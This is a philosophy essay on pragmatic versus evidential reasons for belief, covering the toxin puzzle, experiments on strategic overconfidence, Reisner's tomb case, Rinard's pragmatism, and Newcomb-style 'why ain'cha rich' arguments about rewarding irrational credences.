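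Even on that account, the evidence may not always determine what you believe. In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Blake Roeber argues that we can believe at will in evenly balanced cases. Suppose you are walking towards a road sign that is a blur from far away, where you should suspend judgment about what it says. From two feet away, you should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber thinks that at some point in between, your evidence supports believing and suspending equally well, and you can do either. If he is right, a small payment might lead you to believe, but the evidence would already have nearly justified that belief. The example also may not extend to credences. At the middle distance you might have a credence of 0.8 that the sign says "Exit 15", and your evidence would not support 0.99 equally well.

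### The drowned son

People who can't make themselves believe something just by deciding to could still hire a hypnotist. Williams imagines a man whose son has almost certainly drowned and who wants to believe that the boy is alive. If he wants this belief because he wants his son to be alive, hypnosis is useless, and he knows it. If he wants relief from unbearable grief, the plan makes sense, although Williams calls it deeply irrational. A reward for believing creates the second kind of motive, because the payer doesn't care whether the belief is true.

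Williams also sees a practical obstacle. Once the man believes that his son is alive, he has to lose every other belief that suggests otherwise, and then the beliefs that support those. Williams fears that the project could end in paranoia. A person who wanted to believe that there is a greatest prime would face the same problem. They would have to forget Euclid's proof or lose the ability to follow it, and the proof is short enough that they might rediscover it.

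### The toxin puzzle

A similar problem arises for intentions. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, because by the afternoon you will already have either received the money or missed your chance.

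You would drink the toxin for a million dollars, since it would only make you ill for a day, but the billionaire is paying you to intend to drink it. By tomorrow afternoon, drinking won't affect whether you get the money, so you will have every reason not to drink. You can foresee this tonight, and if you know that you won't drink, it is hard to see how you can intend to. Kavka rules out tricks such as promising a friend that you will drink, or hiring someone to kill you if you don't. Those would give you a reason to drink, much as Feldman's switch gives you a reason to believe that the lights are off.

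One explanation, in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, is that people cannot intend to do something if they expect to have no motivating reason to do it when the time comes. The main alternative is that drinking would be rational after all, so you can intend to do it. David Gauthier, for instance, argues that it can be rational to carry out a plan if adopting it leaves you better off than you would otherwise have been, and a person who drinks and has a million dollars is better off than one who never formed the intention. The obvious difficulty is that tomorrow afternoon you could keep the money and pour the toxin away. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* describes this approach as arguably the most popular among philosophers, and argues that it fails.

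The puzzle also applies to belief. People normally form an intention because something favors the act, and a belief because something indicates that it is true, but a payment for having the intention or belief does neither. Gauthier's solution has no counterpart for most beliefs, because someone who intends to drink the toxin can carry out the intention, but someone who believes there is a greatest prime can do nothing to make that belief true.

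### Experiments on useful overconfidence

People might still acquire profitable beliefs without deciding to. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that we deceive ourselves to deceive others better, since a person who is confident doesn't have to fake it. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested this on 288 people at a laboratory in Munich. They took an intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters then told half of the participants that they could earn €15 later by convincing others, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group.

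Before any of these meetings, all the participants privately reported their credence that they were in the top two. To encourage honesty, the experimenters asked for the probability *P* at which a participant would be indifferent between a lottery that pays €3 with probability *P* and a bet that pays €3 if the participant is in the top two. The computer then drew a probability at random and gave each participant the option that their answer implied they preferred at that probability. Under this procedure, people do best to report their actual credence.

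The people who expected to persuade others had an average credence of 62.0 percent, compared with 57.8 percent in the control group. Since only half of the participants can be in the top two, both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of persuading others added about four points. The statistical significance of this difference depended on one person in the control group, who gave a credence of 5 percent. But in a follow-up with 400 people, the averages were 60.8 and 54.4 percent, a larger difference and much less likely to be due to chance.

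But the payments for accuracy were weak. If the computer is equally likely to draw any probability, a person who misstates their credence by *d* loses *d*²/2 of the prize on average, so overstating it by 20 percentage points costs about six cents. Participants could have exaggerated at almost no cost, perhaps to seem consistent with what they planned to say later. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for this motive and found no evidence of it.

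They also measured whether confidence persuades. Each contestant saw a ball drawn from an urn in which three quarters of the balls had the color that matched their true result. Some contestants therefore got misleading news by chance, which raised or lowered their confidence independently of their ability or personality. Contestants then met members of the control group, who now played employers, and said in one sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate by 0.32 points, about half of it through the number contestants stated and the rest through their manner. At that rate, the four extra points from the first stage would raise an employer's estimate by a little over one point. In a third of the sessions, employers first had a short lesson in detecting lies. Confidence had no clear effect in those sessions, but a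 fault in the randomization makes them hard to interpret.

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) also found that people overestimated their test performance more when they expected to persuade others. When participants could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. This suggests how a reward can affect belief without any act of will, by leading people to look for welcome evidence and then believe what they find.

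*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele 2021) reports a field experiment with stronger incentives. It surveyed 473 competitive debaters at tournaments that randomly assign speakers to a side fifteen minutes before the debate. By the time the debate began, they were already more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side, and to expect teams on that side to win in other rooms. The effect was only about 21 percent as large as the average in laboratory studies, which may have used more polarizing topics or benefited from journals' preference for positive results. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no detectable effect on the factual beliefs and no statistically significant effect on the debaters' confidence, which makes it less likely that they were merely exaggerating. In the survey on inflation, by contrast, paying for accuracy removed most of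 the partisan difference.

Van Zant (2021) found a different result with people who give advice. Across four experiments, advisors expressed more confidence than they privately had. They did this to promote themselves, and self-deception did not explain it.

The evidence as a whole suggests that a motive to persuade can shift people's sincere beliefs, but only by a few points and where they are uncertain to begin with. None of the experimenters paid people directly for holding a belief, and none got anyone to believe something plainly false, which is what Alston's offer requires.

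### Belief in belief

A person who wants to believe something and can't may instead come to think that believing it is good or proper, which is often easier than believing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this belief in belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Belief* illustrates it with Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see the dragon, he says it is invisible. When they propose to listen for its breathing, he says it is inaudible, and when they suggest throwing flour to reveal its outline, he says flour passes through it. To have these excuses ready, he must expect every test to find an ordinary garage.

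Pascal's opponent could openly admit that he is in this state, since he thinks faith would be good for him but doesn't have it. Yudkowsky thinks such candor is rare. Someone who considers it virtuous to believe will not want to admit that they only admire the belief, so they tell themselves they have it.

Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, distinguish three things usually called belief. Deep belief drives what a person does, stated belief is what they say, and experienced belief determines how they feel after saying it. On their account, people attempt self-deception when they state something that differs from their deep belief, and they succeed if their feelings then match the statement. They can succeed in this sense without changing their deep belief. A mind reader who offered the dragon's owner money for his belief would therefore have to choose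 what to measure. The owner might earn a payment that depended on his feelings, but he would not earn one that depended on what he expected to find in the garage.

### Reasons that nobody can follow directly

Suppose nobody can believe that there is a greatest prime just because they would be paid a million dollars for it. One could argue that the money is then no reason to believe it, because people can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do ("ought" implies "can"). But Alston used the same principle to argue against duties to believe what the evidence supports, since we don't choose those beliefs either. If a lack of voluntary control rules out reasons based on benefits, it also threatens reasons based on evidence. Feldman avoids this result by denying that obligations about belief require voluntary control, but if he is right, the lack of control can't be what rules out the money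 as a reason.

An evidentialist can point out, more narrowly, that evidence moves people to believe without any decision on their part, whereas a reward doesn't. The pragmatists Barry Maguire and Jack Woods accept that later philosophical work on voluntary belief and on "ought implies can" could undermine their view.

People can have a reason to do something they are unable to do. A prisoner has a reason to be at his daughter's wedding even though the door is locked. But if someone unlocked the door, he could go for that reason, whereas it is hard to say what change would let someone believe in a greatest prime for the money. The toxin puzzle is a closer comparison. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Alfred Mele says its agents seem to have an excellent reason to intend to drink and no reason at all to drink. If that description is right, people can have a reason to be in a state of mind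 even though they can't enter it for that reason. A critic will answer that the million is only a reason to make oneself intend to drink, with a hypnotist's help if the rules allowed it.

The same choice arises for belief. If a reason to believe has to be something a person could base the belief on, the billionaire's offer is only a reason to visit the hypnotist. If a reason only has to count in favor of having the belief, the offer is a reason to believe that there is a greatest prime, even for someone with no hypnotist to visit.

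## Is the benefit of a belief a reason to hold it?

Reisner (2008), in *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief*, imagines that you recently saw the tomb of the emperor Augustus in Rome and have no evidence that anyone has moved it since. An eccentric millionaire offers you half his fortune if you believe that the tomb is in Stockholm. Suppose also that he reads minds, so you can't collect by lying, and that you have a pill that would give you the belief.

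Evidentialists and pragmatists agree that the offer is a good reason to want the belief and to take the pill, though it is not evidence about the tomb. In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) concedes that if the question were which beliefs to bring about, the pragmatist "would win hands down". The two sides disagree about whether the money is also a reason to believe that the tomb is in Stockholm.

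Nobody is likely to receive this offer, but pragmatists think that ordinary life contains similar cases. Rinard's *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015) describes a patient whose chance of recovery is about 20 percent if they believe they will survive and about 5 percent if they don't. Even a confident patient will probably die, so the evidence never supports the belief. Reisner's survey *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (2016) gives two examples from ethics. Berislav Marušić argues that two statisticians who marry can't sincerely promise to stay together unless they believe they will, even though they know how often couples like them divorce. Sarah Stroud argues that part of being someone's friend is discounting evidence of their disloyalty. We sympathize with all these believers, which may affect our judgment. The millionaire's offer is a cleaner test because only money is at stake.

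### Shah's argument from transparency

If you wonder whether to believe that it is snowing, you look out of the window and don't ask whether the belief would be pleasant. Shah, following Richard Moran, calls this feature transparency. The question whether to believe that *p* gives way to the question whether *p*, because the answer to the second settles the first. If you ask whether to believe that the tomb is in Stockholm, you think about what you saw in Rome, and the size of the fortune doesn't help you answer.

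The pragmatist Richard Foley, whom Shah quotes, accepts something like this. Someone who is offered a million dollars to become a flat-earther, he says, may see the economic case for the belief and still not be persuaded of it. For Foley, this only shows that our minds prevent us from following some of our reasons. To rule out such reasons, Shah needs a premise that connects reasons with deliberation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

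1. A fact is a reason for you to believe something only if you could believe it for that reason.
2. You could believe it for that reason only if the fact could move you towards the belief by serving as a premise when you deliberate about whether to believe it.
3. Because of transparency, only considerations that bear on whether the belief is true can move you in that way.
4. So only evidence can be a reason for belief.

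The first two steps express the idea that reasons are supposed to guide people. Shah points out that we can sensibly tell someone it would be wonderful if he jumped over the moon, but not that he has a reason to.

Foley would reject this connection between reasons and deliberation. Shah replies that a pragmatist who does so can't explain transparency. On his own explanation, the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief that *p* is correct if and only if *p* is true. Anyone who asks whether to believe that *p* already applies this standard, whereas someone who asks whether to imagine that *p* does not. The pragmatist can't explain transparency by saying that we want true beliefs, because we want other things too, and a husband who would rather not know about his wife's affair still can't settle whether to believe her faithful by asking what would save the marriage. The pragmatist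 also can't say that only evidence influences human beliefs, because wishful thinking does too.

The standard of correctness may not be enough to rule out benefits as reasons for belief, as Shah needs it to. A dictionary settles whether a spelling is correct, but someone who would earn a fortune by misspelling a word has a good reason to misspell it. Shah can answer that people are able to misspell a word for money, whereas nobody can reach a belief by deliberating about money. That is true, but Foley already accepts it. Stephanie Leary, who defends practical reasons for belief, similarly argues that evidentialists who appeal to correctness still have to explain why this standard excludes benefits. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, go further and deny that a norm of truth explains transparency at all.

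The second step also seems to exclude some evidence. Reisner imagines Jim, whom a cult has irreversibly brainwashed into thinking that all scientists are liars. When Jim reads that a distinguished zoologist has carefully documented a new species of mammal, he becomes surer that it doesn't exist. The report can't move him towards believing in the species, so by Shah's test it gives him no reason to believe in it. Most people would say that Jim has an excellent reason but can't respond to it. Foley says the same about the money. *A new argument for pragmatism?* also argues that Shah's constraint causes trouble for evidentialism.

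### Wool socks

Rinard tests the constraint that a reason must lead directly to the thing it favors by applying it to things other than belief. If you are about to go snowshoeing, the fact that wool socks will keep your feet warmer than cotton ones is surely a reason to wear wool socks. But recognizing this reason doesn't put them on your feet. You have to form an intention, open a drawer and pull them on. The millionaire's money works in much the same way. It leads you to intend to take the pill, and you believe only after you swallow it. If the constraint applied to all reasons, there would be no reason to wear wool socks or to live in the country.

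She gives the same reply to Thomas Kelly, who proposes a test for whether a consideration is the basis of a belief. If the belief persists after you recognize that the consideration no longer holds, the consideration probably wasn't the basis. Suppose you take the pill and then learn that the millionaire has gone bankrupt. You will go on believing that the tomb is in Stockholm until you find some way to undo the effect, so by Kelly's test you never believed it on the basis of the money. But if your feet overheat on the trail, you will also go on wearing wool until you sit down and change, even though you clearly wore it for comfort.

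An evidentialist might reply that the warmth of wool is a reason to *intend* to wear it rather than a reason to wear it. Rinard answers with Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a large reward for forming an intention seems unable to produce that intention directly. If that disqualifies the reward as a reason, she argues, then there are no practical reasons for anything under the evidentialist's requirement.

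This last step is less convincing than the sock example. People do form an intention to wear wool directly because it is warm, but not because they would be paid for the intention alone. The snowshoer also differs from the person who took the pill. She can fully explain why she is wearing wool by saying "because it's warmer", whereas "because it made me rich" explains how the other person came to think the tomb is in Stockholm, but not why anyone should think it is there.

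### The wrong kind of reason

Derek Parfit distinguished object-given reasons for an attitude, which come from facts about what the attitude is about, from state-given reasons, which come from facts about having the attitude. This distinction applies to both the toxin and the tomb. Your memory of Rome is an object-given reason to believe that the tomb is there. The fortune, if it is a reason at all, is a state-given reason to believe that the tomb is in Stockholm. Parfit thought that such benefits give us reasons only to want the belief. Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, similarly holds that some of what we ordinarily call reasons for other attitudes are reasons for wanting, intending or trying to have them.

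Philosophers often call the second kind "the wrong kind of reason". *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, by Gertken and Kiesewetter, traces the label to a debate about whether we can define valuable things as those we have reason to favor. In one well-known example, an evil demon will punish you unless you admire him for his determination to punish you. The threat counts in favor of admiring him, but it doesn't make him admirable.

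The demon's determination is a fact about the demon, the object of the admiration, but it is still the wrong kind of reason. Hieronymi (2005) therefore argues in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* that Parfit's distinction draws the line in the wrong place. The distinction has trouble with belief too. Suppose you are interviewing people to run a propaganda campaign, and one candidate leaves you feeling that it would be good to believe she is the best person for the job. That is a fact about the belief, but because she produced the feeling, it is also evidence that she is good at propaganda.

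Hieronymi holds that believing something means settling whether it is true. She proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you give convincing testimony that the butler is guilty, and you are a terrible liar. The threat bears only on whether it would be good to believe him guilty, while the butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it. She calls reasons like the threat extrinsic. She calls reasons like the desire for revenge constitutive, because being convinced by them amounts to having the belief. On this account, the millionaire's fortune is an extrinsic reason for believing that the tomb is in Stockholm, but a constitutive reason for believing that this belief would be worth having.

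This clearly separates the two kinds of reason and explains why the pill-taker's answer about the money sounds beside the point. But it doesn't show that an extrinsic reason isn't a reason. Hieronymi allows that someone who somehow believes the butler is guilty in order to survive is "in a sense" justified, as someone might be who falls asleep or falls in love because it is useful. Reisner counts her among the philosophers who accept both kinds of reason.

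His later survey also objects that "bearing on a question" is ambiguous. Reasons for or against boiling the cabbage are not evidence about whether you will boil it. So for intentions, "bearing on a question" must mean bearing on how one ought to answer it. If the phrase means the same for beliefs, Hieronymi has to assume that one ought to answer by looking only for the truth. Some people on their deathbeds reason that obliteration is too terrible to contemplate, so they will be reincarnated. Most of us think this is bad reasoning, but calling it bad already assumes that reasoning about what is so should track the truth.

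### Is the money only a reason to take the pill?

Evidentialists most commonly hold that the fortune gives you a reason to cause the belief but no reason to have it. Reisner answers with the case of Jill, who has tickets to a concert that admits no latecomers. She has a reason to hurry only because she has a reason to arrive on time. If a friend put her in a car and got her to the door on time, she would still hear the concert. The millionaire likewise pays you for believing, not for making yourself believe. Reisner thinks it would be strange to have a reason to take the means but no reason for the end.

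He then changes the offer to rule out the evidentialist's alternatives. Suppose you already believe the tomb is in Stockholm, perhaps because of a blow to the head. The millionaire will pay only if you did nothing to cause the belief and don't want to have it. You now have no reason to take a pill or to want the belief, since either would forfeit the money. In the most extreme version, the belief saves the world. If benefits can give reasons only for causing or wanting a belief, the evidentialist seems forced to say that nothing counts in favor of being in a state that saves the world. Reisner calls this "a very big bullet" to bite.

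Evidentialists have to admit that the belief in Reisner's example is good to have, but they can still deny that its goodness is a reason to hold it. Shah's remark about the moon draws the same distinction between what would be wonderful and what someone has a reason to do. Kelly points out that being tall has advantages, but nobody thinks it is more rational to be one height than another. If the millionaire paid everyone over six feet tall, it would be good to be tall, but shorter people would have no reason to be taller that they could act on. Belief lies somewhere between height and arriving on time. Unlike height, it responds to reasons, but the money isn't among the reasons it normally responds to.

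### Evidence that does nobody any good

Rinard thinks pragmatists should go further than accepting a few practical reasons for belief. On her view, Robust Pragmatism, a consideration is a reason to believe something if and only if it is a pragmatic consideration in favor of believing it. Pragmatic considerations here include moral ones. On this view, evidence is never a reason for belief just because it is evidence.

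Rinard reaches this view in two steps. First, if benefits are reasons in the patient's case, it would be arbitrary to deny that they are reasons in other cases, as some readers think James did for cases where the evidence is strong. Second, if benefits count in every case, they can explain why evidence normally matters. If a reliable friend says he will pick you up at the airport in a white Toyota Camry, you will find him more easily if you believe him. If an ornithologist tells you that there are black swans in Australia, where you will never go, believing it may still satisfy your curiosity about birds. But if a truth were of no use to anyone and you didn't care about it at all, she thinks the evidence would give you no reason to believe it.

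Kelly objects to any theory that treats epistemic rationality as a way of achieving our goals. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses an example close to one of Kelly's. Max has missed the last episode of his favorite series and plans to watch it after work. A colleague who has never misled him shouts that character X dies. Max very much wanted not to know. Believing the colleague seems to serve none of his goals, but he has excellent evidence that X dies, and that evidence seems to give him a reason to believe it.

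Defenders of the goal-based view have looked for some benefit that Max overlooked. On Mark Schroeder's theory, even a small chance that the information will be useful, for instance in a radio quiz, can give Max a reason to follow the evidence. Willoughby, who accepts the goal-based view, finds this unhelpful because there is also a small chance that ignoring the evidence will be useful, and we don't normally think that gives Max a reason to ignore it. Whatever explains why we notice only the first reason would also explain our judgment about Max without appeal to the quiz. Adam Leite suggests that following the evidence as a general rule serves our goals overall. But if the rule helps Max in this case, he has an ordinary practical reason to follow it, and if it doesn't, any reason he has to follow it isn't based on his goals.

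Willoughby himself advises against claiming that there is a benefit in every case. He thinks real examples without any benefit are much rarer than they look, since Max, for example, would probably prefer not to offend his colleague or seem odd at work. This makes the objection less pressing in practice but doesn't answer it. Suppose nobody, including you, had any interest in where Augustus is buried. Robust Pragmatism would then imply that standing in front of his tomb in Rome gave you no reason to believe it was there. Rinard can say that what you saw still made the proposition probable. She only has to deny that this was a reason to believe it, but many people will find that hard to accept.

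Barry Maguire and Jack Woods offer a version of pragmatism that keeps more of the ordinary view. They compare belief with a game. A chess player has a reason within the game to protect the king, whatever their purpose in playing, but a player who is trying to cheer up a sick child may have a better reason to lose. The rules determine what counts as playing well, but whether the player ought to play well depends on practical reasons. On this view, evidence sets the rules for belief in the same way, and only practical reasons determine whether someone ought to follow them. If Max ignores his colleague, he breaks the rules of belief, but he may not be doing anything he ought not to do.

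### How much money outweighs how much evidence?

Pragmatists who think evidence gives reasons for belief with full authority of their own must explain how these reasons combine with benefits. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, doubts that there is a natural way to combine them. Suppose he offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of books in his office is odd, and $1,000 to disbelieve it. You may reasonably do either, and only suspending judgment earns nothing. But if you had equally strong evidence on both sides, suspending judgment would be the only reasonable response. Berker thinks the best explanation for this difference is that the payments are reasons to bring about a belief rather than reasons for the belief itself. Bringing about a belief is an act, and someone with equally good reasons for two acts may choose either.

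Bradley (2023), in *Can we combine practical and epistemic reason?*, discusses two rules for combining evidence with the benefits of a belief. Under a rule that Reisner proposed, only evidence counts until the benefits reach a certain size, after which evidence doesn't count at all. Suppose a millionaire offers to pay you to believe that a certain tomb is in Rome. If the threshold were $1 million, an offer of $999,999 should have no effect on what you believe, while an offer of $1,000,001 should decide it. The rule also gives a strange result if the millionaire pays you enough merely not to *disbelieve* that the tomb is in Rome. You could then earn the money by believing it or by suspending judgment, and the rule would let you suspend judgment even if you had seen the tomb there yourself. Christopher Howard's rule avoids this result by using the evidence to choose among the options that earn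 the money, but it keeps the threshold.

Bradley objects that Howard's rule ignores how far a belief has to move and how much evidence there is against moving it. He compares Lazy Les, who has hardly thought about God, with Earnest Eric, who has studied the question for years. Both have a credence of 0.2 that God exists, but it should take a larger benefit to move Eric. On Bradley's view, evidence determines a rational state of belief, and benefits can push a person away from it.

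Squared-error loss offers one simple way to put numbers on this picture. If the evidence supports a credence of *e*, adopting a credence of *x* instead adds (*x* − *e*)² to the expected loss. Let *k* be the amount of money that makes up for one full unit of loss. A move from *e* to *x* is then worthwhile if it earns more than

*k*(*x* − *e*)²

Suppose that your evidence supports a credence of 0.01 that the tomb is in Stockholm, that *k* is $1 million, and that the millionaire pays a lump sum for any credence of at least 0.95. Moving from 0.01 to 0.95 costs 0.94² × $1 million, or $883,600. You should move to 0.95 if he offers more than that and stay at 0.01 if he offers less. No lump sum makes a credence between the two best. For someone whose evidence supported a credence of 0.6, moving to 0.95 would cost only 0.35² × $1 million, or $122,500.

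If he instead pays in proportion to your credence, with an amount *B* for certainty, you do best to maximize *Bx* − *k*(*x* − *e*)². The solution is

*x* = *e* + *B*/(2*k*)

up to a maximum of 1. An offer of $100,000 moves you from 0.01 to 0.06, an offer of $1 million moves you to 0.51, and anything from $1.98 million upwards makes you certain. We can allow for the amount of evidence by giving better-informed people a larger *k*. If it is $100,000 for Les and $1 million for Eric, a payment of $100,000 for certainty that God exists moves Les from 0.2 to 0.7, but Eric only to 0.25.

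The model also works for Berker's books. The evidence alone supports a credence of 0.5. If each $1,000 payment requires a credence within 0.05 of 0 or 1, moving just far enough in either direction costs 0.45²*k*. You may move in either direction if *k* is below about $4,900, and should stay at 0.5 if it is higher. So a single calculation can accommodate both patterns that Berker describes.

It is hard to choose *k*, because nothing you saw in Rome indicates how many dollars an error about the tomb is worth. If *k* measures only the practical loss from an error, such as a wasted trip to Stockholm, you are comparing one practical consideration with another, and Rinard would say there is nothing else to compare. If *k* is supposed to represent the force of the evidence itself, the pragmatist has to defend an exchange rate between evidence and money. An evidentialist can accept all the arithmetic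 as an answer to a different question, namely which credence you would benefit most from giving yourself.

### Words and substance

Some of the dispute is therefore about what to call a reason. Some pragmatists are what Berker calls separatists. They think that you can have decisive evidential reason to reject a belief and decisive practical reason to hold it, and that there is no further question about what you should believe overall. Such a pragmatist agrees with Shah that the evidence counts against a tomb in Stockholm, that the money counts in favor of taking the pill, and that neither outweighs the other. They disagree only about whether to call the money a reason to believe or a reason to bring the belief about. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, similarly distinguishes the reasons that make a belief rational from all the reasons to have it. If evidentialists mean the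 former and pragmatists mean the latter, they may both be right.

Pragmatists who think that evidence and benefits combine into a single verdict have a substantive disagreement with Shah, not merely a verbal one. Reisner argues that if you ought to make yourself believe that the tomb is in Stockholm, and also ought to believe that it isn't, you can't do everything you ought to do. He takes this as a problem for evidentialists who think that practical and evidential demands are comparable. Shah can reply that the two requirements are answers to different questions, and that a person may be unable to comply with both. Whether there is a third question, about what to believe all things considered, is a substantive issue. So is the question Max raises, whether evidence has any authority over a person who has nothing to gain from the truth.

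Benefits might also affect what we should believe without being reasons for belief. In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal distinguishes pragmatism about reasons from pragmatic encroachment. On a typical version of pragmatic encroachment, high stakes raise the amount of evidence you need. If someone would die because you were wrong about the tomb, you might need to check again before believing that it is in Rome. But the millionaire's offer wouldn't make it any more believable that the tomb is in Stockholm, so an evidentialist could accept this kind of influence.

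Rinard thinks that neither side has an argument that should convince the other. *Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* suggests that the debate has been unfair, because philosophers have tried to settle it by collecting evidence for and against each view, which is how evidentialists say we should decide what to believe. A pragmatist who objects to this procedure has to accept the awkward consequence that if the millionaire paid people to believe evidentialism, his money would be a reason to believe it, even if it were false.

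## Is an agent irrational if it loses rewards reserved for irrational beliefs?

Suppose a mind reader gives a million dollars to everyone who is certain that there is a greatest prime number. People who understand Euclid's proof that there isn't one get nothing, while people who have never heard of the proof may get the million. One could take this as a sign that the people who get nothing are doing something wrong. Decision theorists have had a similar argument about acts for decades, because in Newcomb's problem people who take only the opaque box usually get a million dollars, and people who take both usually get a thousand.

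### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers the taunt in his title, which one-boxers aim at two-boxers like him. He says he never had a chance at the million. The opaque box was already empty when he chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that irrational people are "pre-rewarded", since their choice doesn't cause the money to be there.

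Lewis calls the dispute a standoff and admits that one-boxers can consistently reject this answer. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he predicts will choose irrationally by the standards of evidential decision theory. By those standards, taking one box is better whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, since $1,000 is a thousandth of a million. If taking one box is irrational, the predictor rewards it, so the million is almost certain for someone who takes one box and almost certainly missing for someone who takes both. But that makes taking one box rational. A similar contradiction follows if taking both boxes is irrational. If the two choices were tied, neither would be irrational and the predictor would never leave the million, but then taking both would be better. So nobody can reward evidential decision theorists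 for an irrational choice unless the reward comes as a surprise.

A version of the proof applies to belief. If Rinard is right that only benefits are reasons to believe something, nobody can openly offer a pragmatist a large reward for an irrational belief, because the offer would make the belief rational. Evidentialists can be offered such a reward, and they can see in advance that they will lose a prize for believing that there is a greatest prime number. Like Lewis, they have to say that losing the prize doesn't show that they made a mistake.

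Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends that answer with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes only the opaque box every month gets rich, while a green-eyed player who takes both boxes doesn't. But the blue-eyed player gives up $1,000 a month, and is rich only because of their eye color. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor uses a brain scan, the neural property it looks for has the same role as blue eyes.

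Wells thinks riches do indicate rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. People who take the box for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who choose to pay $3,000 for it lose $2,000 on average. He then adds a predictor who controls a light. Whether the light is on or off, buying the box is evidence that it contains the check. If the predictor is perfect, buying raises the probability of the check by a third, which an evidential decision theorist values at about $3,333, more than the $3,000 price. The evidential decision theorist foresees that she will buy the box if she looks at the light, so she pays a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains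 $1,000 on average. Both had the same chance of getting the check, so the coin doesn't explain why she does worse.

In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create, not the wealth they end up with. How this applies to the mind reader depends on what the losers could have done. Suppose he will pay you a million tomorrow if you are then certain that there is a greatest prime, and you have a pill that would make you certain. The money is as available to you as to anyone, and you waste an opportunity if you don't take the pill. If you have no pill and no hypnotist, you are more like the green-eyed player. In both cases, the people who collect the money haven't reasoned better about prime numbers.

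### Fair problems

Some researchers want a decision theory whose followers get rich, so they have to say which losses count against a theory. Many of them work on logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining what its decision procedure outputs, including in the mind of anyone who predicts it. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies (plans for what to choose in each situation), and not directly on their algorithms.

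If someone pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, the problem is fair. Suppose instead that they pay $10 only to agents who choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet. An agent who chooses X for the money gets nothing. This problem is unfair because two agents can make the same choice and receive different payments.

By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. A mind reader who gives a million dollars only to followers of evidential decision theory is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a version of logical decision theory under which agents take one box, and they have found no intuitively fair problem in which it does worse than a rival.

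They also admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows their theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This problem meets the definition because the punishment depends only on what people do, but it seems unfair to Fiona because she always loses and other agents may not.

### Is a credence a choice or part of the algorithm?

The mind reader pays the million to anyone who is certain that there is a greatest prime, whether the certainty came from a pill, a blow to the head or a mistake in algebra. If credences count as choices, as they do in epistemic decision theory, his offer is fair, because any two agents with the same credence receive the same payment. An offer to pay only people who became certain through bad reasoning would be unfair, like the alphabetical one.

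In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell gives a case between these two, in which you earn a reward each time you honestly believe the conclusion of some fallacious reasoning. A commenter objects that the payoff in Chappell's examples depends only on the "ritual of cognition", not on any action. On this view, rewarding a credence always means rewarding an agent's inner workings.

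Read literally, the definition supports the commenter, because people can have different credences and still make all the same choices. Suppose Ana thinks rain is 20 percent likely and would pay $10 to avoid getting wet, while Ben thinks it is 40 percent likely and would pay $5. Both expect an umbrella to be worth $2. If carrying one is the only decision the weather affects, they will always make the same choice. A mind reader who rewards any credence in rain above 30 percent pays Ben and not Ana, so the payment depends on something other than their choices.

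Taking one box in Newcomb's problem affects only the outcome of that problem, whereas a credence also affects the agent's other decisions. Rewarding a credence therefore gives the agent an incentive to change part of what produces its choices.

Even if we count credences as choices, many of these rewards may still not count as fair. Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only for problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate, and anyone who earns the million for believing in a greatest prime has a false belief. They may mean only that the agent should understand the problem it faces, which it can do while being wrong about primes. If they mean that all its beliefs must be accurate, a reward for a credence can be fair only if the credence is accurate. The driving candidate's credence meets this condition because her certainty that she will pass makes her pass.

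### Two payers

Suppose one mind reader pays a million dollars for credence 1 in some proposition *p*, and another pays a million for credence 0 in *p*.

| Credence in *p* | Payer who rewards 1 | Payer who rewards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Anything in between | $0 | $0 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

No row contains a million in both columns, so no fixed credence earns the million from both payers. If an agent has a probability *a* of meeting the payer who rewards credence 1 and a probability *b* of meeting the other, it earns an average of *a* × $1 million with credence 1 and *b* × $1 million with credence 0. It therefore does better with the credence rewarded by the payer it is more likely to meet. Whether *p* is true makes no difference, just as the wager between two rival gods depended on which god was more probable.

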